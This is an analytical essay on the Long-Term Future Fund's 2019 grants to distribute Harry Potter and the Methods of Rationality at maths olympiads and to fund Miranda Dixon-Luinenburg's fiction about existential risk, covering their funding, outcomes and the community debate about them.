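# Funding fiction as outreach on AI risk and rationality: the Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 grants and the debate about them

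## What did the Fund recommend in 2019, who paid, and what came of it?

Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many of them hold some form of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists care a lot about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The Long-Term Future Fund (the Fund) is a pool of donations whose managers recommend grants meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. In December 2020, the Fund said its aims included reducing dangers, particularly those from advanced artificial intelligence and pandemics, and promoting longtermist ideas.

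In 2019 the Fund's managers recommended three grants for fiction. One was to give away copies of an existing novel, and the other two were for Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg to write new fiction.

The existing novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), came out of the rationality community, the readers and organisations around the website LessWrong who study how to reason and decide better. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, founded the site. The novel is a fan fiction that teaches scientific reasoning through characters who investigate magic by forming hypotheses, making predictions and dropping the hypotheses that fail. It is free online and runs to about 2,000 pages in print. Oliver Habryka, the manager who argued for all three recommendations, wrote in the April report of the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) that hundreds of thousands of people had read it, mainly for pleasure, and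 that no other Harry Potter story on fanfiction.net had more reviews.

### How the April round worked

The Fund had five unpaid managers and two advisers at the time. It took applications for about a month, then reopened the round for another two weeks after receiving an unexpected donation of about $715,000. A commenter on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, counted almost 100 applications. Habryka did not dispute the figure and based his reasoning on 100 in a later reply.

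Managers and advisers scored the applications from -5 to +5 in a shared spreadsheet, working mostly alone and abstaining where they had a conflict of interest. The managers then met by video and discussed every application that at least one of them thought was a good idea. Between meetings they contacted referees, spoke to some applicants and debated their disagreements in pairs. Scores changed a lot as a result, and by the end almost every successful application had at least two fairly strong supporters and a combined score above 3.

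Some managers were unhappy with this. In Habryka's account, adding up scores favoured proposals everyone found vaguely good over proposals somebody was excited about. So late in the round they tried a second method, in which each manager proposed how to spend 15% of the budget and then 45%. A grant in the 15% share went ahead mostly on one manager's judgement, unless another manager vetoed it. The managers then added grants from the 45% lists until the money ran out. They went with the second method's list, which had one grant the first lacked and left out one the first included.

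The change matters for unusual proposals such as giving away fan fiction. The managers recommended $923,150 in all, and 15% of that is about $138,000, so one manager could have funded the $28,000 book order without persuading the others. The managers did not publish their scores or allocations, so nobody outside the Fund can tell whether this happened.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that paid the grants, first checked whether each recommendation fitted its charitable objectives and was feasible in practice. Habryka expected one or two of the 23 recommendations to fail on practical grounds. According to EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), the Fund's final record of the round, 21 grants worth $875,150 went through. The two that dropped out were the HPMOR gift and $20,000 for Lauren Lee to work on preventing burnout. Lee's proposed grant did not meet the legal requirements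 for grants to individuals, and CEA declined a revised version as outside the Fund's historical scope.

### Who paid for what

| Round (2019) | Recipient | Purpose | Amount | Payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mikhail Yagudin | Copies of HPMOR for contestants at two mathematics olympiads | $28,000 | A private donor |
| August | Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg | Three-month trial of writing fiction about existential risk | $20,000 (or $13,500) | The Fund |
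| November | Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg | Continuation of the same work | $20,000 | The Fund |

The April recommendation was to fund distributing books, not writing them. In the application, Yagudin cited oral agreements between EA Russia and the organisers of two contests, who would hand out the books as prizes. The contests were the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in St Petersburg. Yagudin expected about 650 students, some 200 at EGMO and 450 at the IMO, which works out at no more than $43 per four-volume set. Yagudin later guessed $34 to $40 per set for Kyiv.

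None of this money came from the Fund. EGMO opened on 7 April, too soon for CEA to finish its checks, so a private donor paid for the books before CEA had decided. EA Funds lists the gift under recommendations that CEA did not approve, which is accurate but easy to misread as a rejection, and CEA never rejected the books. An entry in EA Funds' *Grants Database* also doesn't prove that the Fund paid, because the database covers grants that managers recommended, including some the Fund did not pay.

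The amount of Dixon-Luinenburg's August grant is less certain. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) gave it as $13,500 on the EA Forum, but EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019) lists $20,000. The higher figure is more likely, because EA Funds reports a total of $415,697 for the round's 13 grants, all of them already made, and the individual grants add up to that total only if Dixon-Luinenburg received $20,000.

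In November Habryka (2019) announced the second $20,000, in a round of 15 grants totaling $466,000. If the higher August figure is right, the Fund spent $40,000 on new fiction that year, a little over 2% of the roughly $1.76 million across the three rounds.

### What became of the books

The Kyiv half of the plan went ahead. *Observations on EGMO 2019* (Myers, 2019) gives an eyewitness account of the closing party on 12 April, where the organisers had many boxes of HPMOR and gave each team leader four hardback volumes for every medallist on the team. The British leaders received sixteen volumes for their four students, some of whom had already left the party and got their books later. Myers also raised the problem of extra weight for medallists who had arrived with suitcases almost at the airline's limit.

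The number of sets the organisers had is not public, but the medal count allows an estimate of how many they gave away. EGMO records 196 contestants that year and 19 gold, 37 silver and 56 bronze medals. If all 112 medallists got a set, as Myers reports, the organisers gave away 448 volumes, a little over half of what Yagudin had planned for Kyiv. Habryka had added a note to the April report saying that all 650 expected contestants counted as medallists because they had qualified to take part. In Kyiv, however, 84 contestants won no medal and presumably received no books.

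Nobody seems to have published a follow-up of those who did get them. Whether they read HPMOR, or did anything differently afterwards, is unknown.

The pandemic disrupted the larger part of the plan, the IMO sets, which made up a little over $19,000 of the $28,000 at Yagudin's original price. The IMO moved from July to 19–28 September 2020 and was held remotely for the first time (Steinberg, 2020, *Three-time maths Olympian William Steinberg on the 2020 IMO*). Contestants took part from their home countries, and *IMO 2020 Report* (Nath, 2020) describes a New Zealand team divided between Auckland and Christchurch. The organisers therefore could not hand out the books in person. They could have posted them, but there is no public record that they did, or of what happened to the money.

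A larger distribution of HPMOR in Russia is sometimes confused with this one. Mikhail Samin's team crowdfunded the printing of about 21,000 copies of the Russian translation, and in December 2022 it began sending them to olympiad winners who asked for one. In *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners who've received HPMOR*, Samin (2025) asked for someone to contact these students, and a commenter assumed they had been reached through the $28,000 gift from 2019. Samin replied that the projects were unconnected and that no effective altruism money had gone into the printing.

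Habryka had written in April that Yagudin was coordinating with the team behind the Russian printing. Samin, who belonged to that team, called this false in the same reply and added that most of the money should have been returned because the 2020 IMO was cancelled. The contest did take place, but the question about the unspent money is still fair and has no public answer.

### What became of the fiction

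There is even less evidence about Dixon-Luinenburg's writing, and it comes from the funder. When Habryka recommended the second grant, the managers had seen some drafts and documents and thought them promising enough to fund further. A book was in progress, and the managers thought Dixon-Luinenburg should look for independent funding after this round. They hoped the book would by then be far enough along for outsiders to judge.

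This shows that the first grant produced some writing, but it is weak evidence of quality because the judgement rests on unpublished drafts and comes from the manager who had backed the project. Habryka did not mention a title, length or completion date. No published assessment covers what the second $20,000 produced or whether the book came out.

The only systematic review of the Fund's early grantees does not quite cover these grants. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) looked at the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, whose recipients had had at least two years to show results. Ozzie Gooen, who had received $70,000 in the April round, suggested the review. For each grant, Sempere briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum and drew a conclusion from the results, aiming for most of the value of a full evaluation in a fifth of the time. Sempere excluded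 five grants worth $195,000 because of a perceived conflict of interest. The results for the other 23 were as follows.

| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere gives a success rate of 30 to 40%. Sempere found this disappointing at first, but then allowed that it might be about right for a funder that takes risks in the hope of a few large successes. The top two rows hold 11 of the 23 grants, or 48%, and 41% of the money. Sempere's lower range fits only if the total includes the five unexamined grants. Either way, the figure depends heavily on the last row, which holds more than a third of the money. Sempere at first took the lack of an online trace as a sign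 of failure, but then followed up on some of the grantees and learned that they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The lack of news about Dixon-Luinenburg's book could likewise mean that it was abandoned or that it was finished but not published.

The period Sempere covered includes the HPMOR recommendation but not the August and November grants. But he kept most of his individual verdicts private, because a harsh and possibly mistaken public judgement could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk. The public version discusses only two grantees, neither of whom had asked for money for fiction.

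One of the two is still a useful comparison because it also funded outreach. Robert Miles received $39,000 in April 2019 to make videos about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at about seven cents a view and rated the grant more successful than expected. He conceded, however, that the deciding factor was whether viewers became researchers or donors, or whether the videos changed society more broadly, and that nobody had a good measure of this. The books in Kyiv lack even the equivalent of a view count, since giving a set to a team leader doesn't mean that anyone has read it.

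Results are scarce for other grants too. In 2024 *Review of Past Grants*, a post on the EA Forum, criticized EA Funds for publishing payout reports but hardly any reports on outcomes. It cited a July 2022 grant of $100,000 to Lone Pine Games for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI system that lets people switch it off. The post reported finding no mention of the game online after almost two years.

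## Why give HPMOR to mathematics olympiad contestants, and was it a mistake?

Habryka hoped that HPMOR would teach very able teenagers to reason better and that some of them would later improve the long-term future. The grant was defensible as a $28,000 experiment, but it was a mistake to set it up so that nobody would learn much from it. Habryka published no comparison with other ways of reaching the same students, and neither he nor Yagudin published a plan for finding out whether the contestants read the books.

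In the Long-Term Future Fund's April report, Habryka divided the case for the grant into three questions: what reading HPMOR does to people, whether olympiad contestants are the right readers, and whether the team could carry out the project.

### What does reading HPMOR do to people?

Habryka's evidence came from people he knew. He wrote that a substantial number of leading people in the community had joined after feeling a deep connection to HPMOR and credited it with much of their approach to working on the long-term future. These people included some of the April grantees and some of the people choosing the grants.

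This shows that the book can have a large effect on a reader, but not how often it does. Habryka was looking at the few readers, out of hundreds of thousands, who ended up in his own community. Those readers had also chosen the book themselves, whereas the contestants would get it as a prize.

The rest of his answer was a reading of the book itself. Habryka considers quantitative and scientific thinking the most powerful tool humanity has found, and he argued that HPMOR teaches it in three ways:

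- The reader follows the thoughts of characters as they test their ideas about the world. When the evidence isn't decisive, the characters adjust how likely they think a hypothesis is.
- Scientific results are part of the plot. The story uses research on cognitive biases, genetic selection, programming loops and Bayesian reasoning (revising beliefs by the rules of probability). These ideas constrain what can happen in the story, so characters need them to work out what to do.
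- Readers can work out the answers before the end, and Habryka wrote that many had done so with the methods the book teaches. He thought this trained people to treat the universe as understandable in principle, an attitude he considered necessary for affecting the distant future on purpose.

He added that some of the characters care intensely about humanity's future and act on that concern. This matters to the argument because better reasoning alone would not lead anyone to work on existential risk.

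All of this describes the book's contents. Habryka cited no test of whether readers reason better about anything outside the story, so his answer to the first question is based on people he knows and his own judgement of the text.

### Are olympiad contestants the right readers?

Habryka expected olympiads to select strongly for intelligence and weakly for conscientiousness and creativity. The contestants are also young enough to change direction, since most have not yet chosen a university. He had taken part in events run by SPARC, a summer programme on reasoning for mathematically gifted school students, and found the participants altruistic, helpful to one another and ambitious. He thought they were at least somewhat representative of olympiad contestants, which is doubtful because students who attend a summer programme on reasoning have already shown an interest in the subject.

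Denkenberger, a commenter, asked why the plan favoured mathematics over science or engineering. Habryka replied that interested mathematicians could go on to SPARC or its European counterpart, ESPR. He also thought that the mathematics olympiads were the largest and drew the best people, and that mathematical skill was a better sign of general intelligence and more useful for AI alignment. Another commenter cited a 2018 paper by Agarwal and Gaule, which found that IMO gold medallists were 50 times more likely than PhD graduates of the top ten American programmes to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

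The report described who would get the books less carefully. They were for "winners" according to its title for the grant and for medallists according to the application, but the budget covered every contestant. Habryka's note that they were all medallists is wrong for the IMO as well as for Kyiv. The IMO's regulations allow medals for at most half the contestants, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of about 1:2:3. Based on Yagudin's attendance figures and the share of contestants who won medals in Kyiv, about 340 contestants would have won medals at the two contests, fewer than 60 of them gold.

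This does little to weaken the argument about talent, since everyone at the IMO has already passed a national selection. It does weaken the comparison with Fields Medal winners, which applies only to gold medallists. Buying books for the medallists alone would also have cost less, about $14,500 at $43 a set, which is roughly half of what the managers recommended.

### Could the team deliver?

Habryka called this the weakest link in the argument. He did not know Yagudin, had little information about the team and had received no strong endorsement of it. He was reassured that the team was coordinating with SPARC, which gave similar books to similar students, and with the group behind the Russian printing of HPMOR. He also thought little could go wrong.

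Samin's later denial casts doubt on the link with the Russian printers. Still, the team got the books to Kyiv on time, and the pandemic rather than incompetence disrupted the plan for St Petersburg. Habryka's bet that the team could deliver the books was reasonable and mostly proved right.

### Did the grant meet effective altruism's standard of evidence?

The most thorough critic, a commenter called Morgan, argued that the grant felt right but lacked the evidence and careful analysis that effective altruism promises. Morgan accepted that the Fund existed partly to take risks, but thought that a risky grant with no data behind it needs especially strong reasoning, and that a newcomer who read about this one would be put off the whole movement.

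Habryka replied that his explanation of this grant was among the three longest he had written for the round. He expected it to make sense to people who knew the field, though not necessarily to convince a complete outsider. He argued that grantmakers should fund whatever they think will work best, even if some of their evidence is hard to convey, and should then explain as much of their reasoning as they can and look for counterarguments.

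This is a fair general defence of relying on judgement, since a fund that only made grants whose value it could prove to strangers would miss most early projects. But Morgan had also made a narrower claim, that nothing showed the books to be a *more* cost-effective way of interesting these students in the long-term future than the alternatives. That objection stands, because Habryka did not estimate how many contestants would read the book or how many readers would change their plans, and he gave no figures for any alternative.

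Weak evidence beforehand would matter less if somebody had planned to collect better evidence afterwards. When a commenter asked about follow-up, Habryka answered that the managers were short of time and that he expected to review past results when grantees applied again. That works for a researcher who needs more money the next year, but not for a single gift of books. Habryka also wrote that he was considering similar gifts at other competitions but wanted to see how this one turned out first, though it's hard to see how he would have found out.

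One of Morgan's two further complaints was that EA Russia had promised the books before it had the money, so the grant might just free up $28,000 for something else. Yagudin explained that the team had only asked the organisers whether they would like the books if a sponsor turned up, which settles the matter of the promise. Habryka added that without the grant there would probably be no books. That is less certain, because a private donor paid within weeks, although the donor may only have heard of the project because the managers recommended it. EA Funds records that a private donor also paid for Lauren Lee's project after CEA turned it down, so at least some donors were willing to fund unusual projects.

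The other complaint was about disclosure. Morgan argued, rightly, that introductory material recommending EA Funds to newcomers as the standard way to donate effectively should have made the risks much clearer. Habryka pointed to the Fund's page, which warned off donors who preferred established organisations. He conceded that this was not quite the same as a warning about risky grants and offered to propose new wording to the other managers.

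### Would other books have done more?

Morgan asked why anyone would give contestants a novel that barely mentions effective altruism if the aim was to bring them into the movement. *The Life You Can Save*, *Doing Good Better* and *80,000 Hours* are about the movement and cost less, and Peter Singer's TED talk is free. Another commenter thought that material on effective altruism or AI would do more than 2,000 printed pages of HPMOR, for less money.

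Jan Kulveit answered that nobody should be trying to persuade IMO contestants to join a movement. He would rather they thought better, more independently and about the long term, and said it would also be good if they found major flaws in effective altruism and became its critics. Habryka agreed. He saw some value in showing contestants that there was a community concerned with the long-term future, but thought trying to recruit high-school students would be wrong. He expected contestants to see the other books as recruitment material.

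HPMOR was also a practical choice because the organisers Yagudin contacted had read it and liked the idea of giving it away. Yagudin doubted they would have accepted the other titles as prizes, and Habryka did not think it feasible to distribute something the organisers were not keen on.

The practical reply answers the case for other books, at least for these two events, but not the wider question of whether to spend the money on olympiad prizes at all. The reply about aims is less convincing because the application had a different emphasis. It said that the gift would let the effective altruism or rationality communities "establish initial contact" with about 650 gifted students, and that a leaflet about both could be included. Yagudin also told Morgan that he shared the worry that HPMOR was too distant from effective altruism, and that he hoped the leaflet and the summer programmes would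 make up for it. Habryka may well have supported the project purely to improve contestants' thinking, but the applicant also wanted to reach possible future members of those communities.

### Do olympiad contestants need help with reasoning?

Morgan doubted it. Olympiad winners have already shown that they can reason, and they surely know Bayes' rule.

Ben Pace, another commenter, replied that there are many levels of skill above a typical contestant's. His example was Nick Bostrom, a philosopher of existential risk whom politicians and the founders of AI companies consult. Pace had also known students at Oxford who calculated very well but could not apply the mathematics to a practical problem, or even say exactly what they had done. He thought the ability to think clearly despite contrary incentives mattered much more than belonging to effective altruism, and he regarded this grant as one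 of the safest bets on the list. Habryka agreed that contestants lacked some of these skills, basing this partly on SPARC events he had taken part in that tried to teach them. He added that a few exceptional people account for most intellectual progress, so even a small improvement in their judgement could matter a lot.

Pace and Habryka are right that competition mathematics is different from good judgement. An olympiad problem has a known answer and a time limit, while a decision about a career or a research field has neither. But Pace also wrote that the higher skills are hard to teach, even to the brightest people. If years at a leading university often fail to teach them, there needs to be a good reason to expect a novel to succeed. Pace's main reason was that Yudkowsky explains scientific reasoning unusually well. So Morgan was wrong to think that contestants had nothing to learn, but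 it is unclear whether HPMOR would teach them these skills.

### Were four hardbacks worth the money?

When a commenter named Matthew called $43 a set high, Yagudin explained that it was an upper bound, because the price of printing on demand was uncertain at the time of the application. Yagudin now expected the Kyiv sets to cost somewhat less, and the IMO sets even less because the order was larger. Even the upper bound comes to less than $11 a volume, which is reasonable, as Matthew agreed.

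Contestants might not want four volumes. Matthew estimated that a set weighed about two kilograms and thought he would find it a nuisance to receive one without asking for it. In Kyiv, Myers had the same worry about the medallists' luggage. Another commenter recommended giving the first 17 chapters, which the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, was believed to hand out in print. Anyone who enjoyed those could finish the book online. The same commenter liked the idea of a printed gift because people who receive one may feel obliged to try reading it.

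Rob Bensinger argued that readers would find it easier to start a 200-page book with five sequels than an 1,800-page book, even if the text were identical. He suggested splitting the novel into six volumes and handing out the first two or three, with a note inviting readers to write in for the rest. A commenter, BryonyMC, suggested printing only the first volume and spending the rest of the money on an audio version, but fans had already made one for free.

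Habryka answered that a full set would feel like a real prize, and that having to ask for the later volumes would put off more people than the size of the set would. He had lent his own printed copy to at least five people, and guessed that perhaps one of them would have read the book if he had given them only a link or a few chapters. He had generally been less successful with the booklets. One defender of the full set valued a good first impression on a top IMO performer at more than $50, and estimated that the set cost about $30 more than a booklet.

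Five loans are very little evidence, especially as a friend who lends a book usually recommends it too. Habryka admitted that he was not very confident and that the choice was close. This was also the easiest disagreement in the debate to settle by experiment. Yagudin could, for example, have given some national teams the full set and others the booklet, then asked both groups a few months later how far they had read. He had no time to try different formats in Kyiv but promised to consider the suggestions for the IMO. The pandemic then made it impossible to hand out prizes there in person, so the objection remains unanswered.

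### Could the gift damage the movement's reputation?

One commenter thought Habryka had underestimated the risk of bad publicity. Another, whose concerns were minor, said the gift might leave a contestant with a poor opinion of the people behind it, because some people think HPMOR is badly written and others dislike fan fiction altogether.

Habryka replied that the books would come with a pamphlet about SPARC and ESPR but would not explicitly mention effective altruism, and that many olympiad contestants already knew of HPMOR. He argued that at worst some of them would dislike the book or CFAR, and that CFAR gains more from enthusiasts than it loses from people who are mildly put off. This is a good answer as far as the contestants are concerned, but it weakens his main case. If HPMOR was already well known among contestants and free online, many of those most likely to enjoy it had probably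 read it, so a printed set would make less difference.

Publishing the grant caused a sharper dispute. The commenter kbog thought that the gift was harmless but that posting the details could be very bad publicity, and that the Fund should make such a grant privately or not at all. Readers downvoted the comment. Habryka had deliberately done the opposite, writing in the Fund's report that some of his grants had arguments that were easier to defend in public, but that he had tried to give the ones that actually persuaded him.

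kbog's prediction of ridicule was correct. On SneerClub, a Reddit forum for mocking the rationality community, users started a thread called *Let's use $30,000 dollars to give away (already freely available) Harry Potter*. One user objected that winners deserved a reward rather than a punishment, and another joked that the losers would get two copies. They were especially amused by Habryka's admission that the team was the weakest link. These were people who already despised the movement, though, and their jokes are no evidence that contestants, organisers or donors thought less of it.

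An anonymous commenter on the EA Forum also mocked the grant, listing "$28,000 to print hardback copies of fanfiction" among several others and ending with "Wow". Someone replied that the comment was rude but had a point, because supporters of a plan that looks absurd from outside should be very sure of their reasons. Habryka thought a project's weirdness was little evidence of its impact in either direction. He seems to be right. Keeping the grant private would have been worse than the embarrassment of disclosing it, because donors to a pooled fund can only judge its managers if they know what the managers support and why. Secrecy would also have looked far worse if it had come out.

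### Was it right to influence school students this way?

Habryka himself wrote that anyone who tries to change the course of minors' lives must respect their autonomy and avoid social pressure they may not yet know how to handle. He relied on the olympiad organisers to ensure this, since they have long experience of looking after young people.

A book given as a prize puts very little pressure on students, who can leave it unread and don't have to meet anyone from the movement. But the organisers could only act as a safeguard if they understood what the gift was for. Yagudin wrote that he had not approached them as a representative of effective altruism because he was mindful of the risk to its reputation. If they saw only a popular novel that they liked, they had no reason to think about the leaflet or the summer programmes it advertised. The gift was probably harmless, but it would have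 been better to tell the organisers plainly who was behind it, even if they might then have refused.

### Should another fund have paid?

The commenter who raised the reputational risk also thought the project belonged with the EA Meta Fund, a sister fund for projects that build up the effective altruism movement. Habryka admitted he was confused about the boundary between the two funds. The long-term future is hard to influence directly, so he expected many good projects to work by first introducing people to the community or improving how institutions make decisions. His rule of thumb was to check for overlap with the Meta Fund and support worthwhile projects it was not covering.

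Milan Griffes suggested that the Fund handle all movement-building for the long-term future and the Meta Fund handle the rest. Habryka preferred that separate groups of managers review the same applications, because a single group would miss good projects. His condition was that the groups warn each other about possible harms. Otherwise, a project that one group had rejected as dangerous could get money from the other.

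This reply is sound, because donors to the Fund wanted to improve the long-term future, and a project can do that through education as well as research. CEA might still have disagreed, since it took a narrower view of the Fund's scope when it turned down Lee's revised proposal.

### Did the criticism do more harm than good?

After reading or skimming more than 180 comments, one commenter counted four recommendations, worth $138,000 in total, that had drawn repeated and unresolved concern: the HPMOR gift, two grants totaling $40,000 to individuals without a specific project, and $70,000 for the forecasting platform Metaculus. The commenter took no position on whether these grants were good, but thought they were the kind of experiment that donors should expect from the Fund. They also considered the round a great improvement on earlier ones, because 20 of the 23 recommendations went to projects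 that individual donors and larger funders would probably have missed.

Others worried about the tone of the debate. One commenter found the report more informative than a typical one from GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for its detailed research. The commenter feared that having to defend 14 write-ups against rude and uncharitable comments would discourage anyone from publishing such a report again. Another compared the critics to a parent who complains that a grown-up child never phones, even when the child has just phoned. A third expected harsh attacks to make fund managers harder to recruit. A prospective applicant disagreed, arguing that people with so much influence over the movement's money need to hear all the criticism they can get.

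Habryka had the most reason to complain, but he later wrote that he was quite happy with the reception and thought the conversations had turned out well. The objections to HPMOR had led to a price breakdown, a clearer account of the agreement with the organisers and a promise to reconsider the format. Not every manager would have tolerated the same treatment, however, and several of the people who asked for more restraint remarked on how unusual Habryka's patience was.

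## Why pay someone to write new fiction about existential risk?

The managers could read HPMOR before deciding whether to give it away, but Dixon-Luinenburg's novel did not exist yet, so they had to judge an idea and an author. A three-month trial was a sensible way to do that. Habryka's wider case for funding fiction was weaker, because he relied on famous successes and did not estimate how often such projects fail.

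### The proposal

Dixon-Luinenburg wanted to spend three months finding out whether she could write an original work about existential risk, rationality and effective altruism. It would also deal with burnout, long-term planning and cooperation between people with different beliefs. She expected a good novel to take about a year. By the end of the three months, she hoped to have a detailed outline and several chapters, and to know whether writing full-time suited her.

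She had already written nine "books" of fan fiction with effective altruist themes over the previous two years, 1.2 million words in all, mostly while working full-time. They were based on Mercedes Lackey's fantasy trilogy *The Last Herald-Mage*. She had read up on AI safety, decision theory, medieval history and economics to write them. About ten test readers, all effective altruists, told her how well each part handled its topics.

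In the August report of the Long-Term Future Fund (2019), Habryka considered whether such fiction is valuable, whether Dixon-Luinenburg could write it, and whether a grant would change the result. He expected the grant to surprise or confuse many readers. He was fairly confident that grants like it were worth considering, but could imagine changing his mind.

### Habryka's examples from history

Habryka argued that fiction has a strong record of spreading important ideas and attracting talented people. He gave four examples:

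- HPMOR, which he thought was very likely the most important single means of recruiting productive AI alignment researchers.
- The novels of Ayn Rand, which he credited with a large role in the rise and spread of neoliberalism. The economist Friedrich Hayek had counted fiction writers among the "secondhand dealers in ideas" who carry a doctrine to the public.
- The shared myths and stories behind almost every major religion, culture and nation.
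- Francis Bacon's unfinished utopian novel *New Atlantis*, often cited as the main inspiration for the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences.

He claimed that HPMOR's effect was good. For the other three he claimed only that the effect was large.

It is hard to show from history how much fiction has influenced people's ideas. Hayek's 1949 essay "The Intellectuals and Socialism" lists writers of fiction among the dealers in ideas, but it also lists journalists, teachers, ministers and cartoonists, so it doesn't show that novels mattered more than newspapers. As Habryka acknowledged, religious believers usually take their stories to be true, so scripture is a poor guide to what a novel can do. Bacon set out his programme for science in non-fiction as well as fiction, and the Royal Society began more than thirty years after his death, so it is hard to tell how much his fiction contributed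 to it.

The bigger problem is that Habryka looked only at successes, as he did with his evidence about HPMOR's readers. To show how likely a new novel is to have a large effect, he would also have needed to count the failures, including all the novels with a message that were hardly read. HPMOR is also an odd precedent for a grant, since no fund commissioned it.

Ben West raised much of this in the comments on the August report. He agreed that some fiction had changed the world but guessed that most has almost no impact, and he asked what would count as success for this grant. He suggested a place on an influential reading list, such as the military reading lists that often include the science fiction novel *Ender's Game*. Habryka liked this as one measure among several.

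West also asked why *Crystal Society*, a novel plainly about the alignment problem, had recruited far fewer people than HPMOR, which is not about alignment. He later added *Friendship is Optimal* as another example, a fan fiction that also seemed well suited to introducing the subject. Habryka called it a good question and promised a proper answer. When West reminded him, Habryka was busy with two grant rounds and asked for another two weeks, but the thread contains no answer.

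Another commenter, Liam Donovan, suggested that the best recruiting books may be those aimed at people still a step or two away from the cause. HPMOR appealed to quantitatively minded readers who would enjoy thinking about rationality, while *Crystal Society* appealed to people already interested in alignment. This is only a guess, but if he is right, a novel openly about existential risk may recruit less effectively than one about something else.

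### What fiction does well and badly

Habryka also argued that fiction is better than non-fiction at teaching habits of thought, as he had argued for HPMOR in April. People remember Aesop's fables more easily than a book of moral precepts. Stories can also establish norms by showing what happens to those who follow or break them, and they give readers a common language by explaining new concepts and using them in conversation. A concrete picture of a good future can give people a goal to work towards together. Stories also reach more people, since most of us find them more exciting than abstract descriptions.

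Habryka also described drawbacks. Novels rarely contain graphs or tables, so they are a bad place to weigh ideas that depend on data. They are also bad at conveying precise technical definitions and at carrying on a debate with other researchers. People reason better from a distance about some topics, such as certain ethical puzzles and problems whose mathematics has no neat everyday counterpart. A novelist can get around some of these limits by putting passages of explanation into the story.

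Existential risk involves both kinds of topic. Estimating how likely an engineered pandemic or an advanced AI system is to kill everyone takes data, careful definitions and expert debate, which novels handle badly. But people who work on these risks also need to stay calm in a crisis, plan over decades and cooperate with people they disagree with. Fiction can show these skills well, and much of Dixon-Luinenburg's proposal was about them. Her project therefore made more sense as a way to help people work on hard problems than to convince them that the danger is real.

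Habryka concluded that writing on existential risk, rationality and effective altruism leaned too heavily towards non-fiction, and he was excited to experiment with fiction. That is a fair reason for a small trial but a weak one for anything larger, since writers might have favoured non-fiction because it works better.

### Fiction as false evidence

Yudkowsky, who wrote HPMOR, gave grounds for an objection in principle to using fiction this way. In a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he complained that people kept bringing up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* when the subject was advanced AI. Screenwriters choose events that make a good story, so a film is no evidence of what will happen. Yudkowsky thought a film could distort people's thinking even if they knew it was invented, because they start from its scenario and neglect possibilities that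 nobody has dramatised.

The best answer is that a story can teach something without serving as evidence for it. A reader who first learns about Bayes' rule from HPMOR can check it in a textbook, and can test a technique for handling disagreements by trying it.

This answer works for methods, but less well for some of the other strengths on Habryka's list. An author who uses a story to teach a norm by showing its consequences also chooses those consequences. Even a thoroughly researched novel in which an AI system destroys humanity is no better as a forecast than *The Terminator*. Dixon-Luinenburg's test readers could catch a misdescribed concept but could not make her plot more likely to come true.

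### Was Dixon-Luinenburg the right author?

Habryka was confident in her partly because a few people whose taste he trusted had read her fan fiction. Many of them said they had learned something valuable from it, such as how to manage a crisis or think about moral philosophy. She had also written consistently good posts on LessWrong and her own blog for several years.

Much of Habryka's other evidence was about Dixon-Luinenburg's reliability. She had worked in operations at CEA, helped run SPARC two years in a row and volunteered at 11 other CFAR workshops, and he had seen her complete many difficult projects. He took this as a sign that she could motivate herself and promote the book beyond effective altruists and rationalists.

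That is good evidence that she would do the work, but weak evidence that strangers would want to read it. All her test readers already belonged to the movement, and Habryka gave no readership figures for the fan fiction. His two main worries were that she would lose motivation when writing for a purpose rather than for pleasure, and that the book would be engaging but teach readers little. He should also have included the risk that few people would read it.

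Habryka also wrote that he chose the project partly because Dixon-Luinenburg was the only applicant in a field he considered promising and neglected. He often recommended the only available project of a kind he thought important, if it met a moderate standard of quality. This is understandable for a fund that depends on applications, but it meant the managers never compared her with other novelists.

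### Would she have written it anyway?

Dixon-Luinenburg had already written a huge amount without a grant, so Habryka gave three reasons for funding her. He thought it wrong to refuse to pay people just because they would do valuable work for free, since rewards help them stay motivated over the long term. The grant would also set a precedent and encourage other writers, just as the possibility of funding had helped motivate Dixon-Luinenburg to start. Finally, she would do better work full-time than in her spare time, especially on the parts she found less stimulating, which he expected to include editing and restructuring.

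The last reason is the most convincing. The author needed time to revise rather than help writing more, since she already averaged 60,000 words a month. Her application said she wanted to produce a shorter version of the fan fiction with a stronger beginning and better pacing. The argument about rewards is weaker because it alone would justify paying for any good work that was going to happen anyway.

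The precedent is harder to judge, and Timothy Underwood, the one later novelist the Fund is known to have supported, doesn't seem to have been following it. He made a living from self-published *Pride and Prejudice* fan fiction. In his 2020 essay *When can writing fiction change the world*, he explained that he decided to write novels about AI after conversations at an online effective altruism event and after seeing text written by GPT-3, an early language model.

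### Why the Fund told her to look elsewhere

When the Long-Term Future Fund renewed the grant in November, Habryka gave essentially the same reasons as before. He also advised finding other funding afterwards, though not as a judgment against the book. When a commenter asked who should support larger projects, he described the Fund as a place to start. The Fund would pay for a project until it had made enough progress for bigger funders, such as the foundation Open Philanthropy, to evaluate it more easily.

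The commenter doubted that this handover worked well. Large donors gave sporadically and explained little. About half of the seven or so effective altruist organisations the commenter knew well were frustrated with the funding available.

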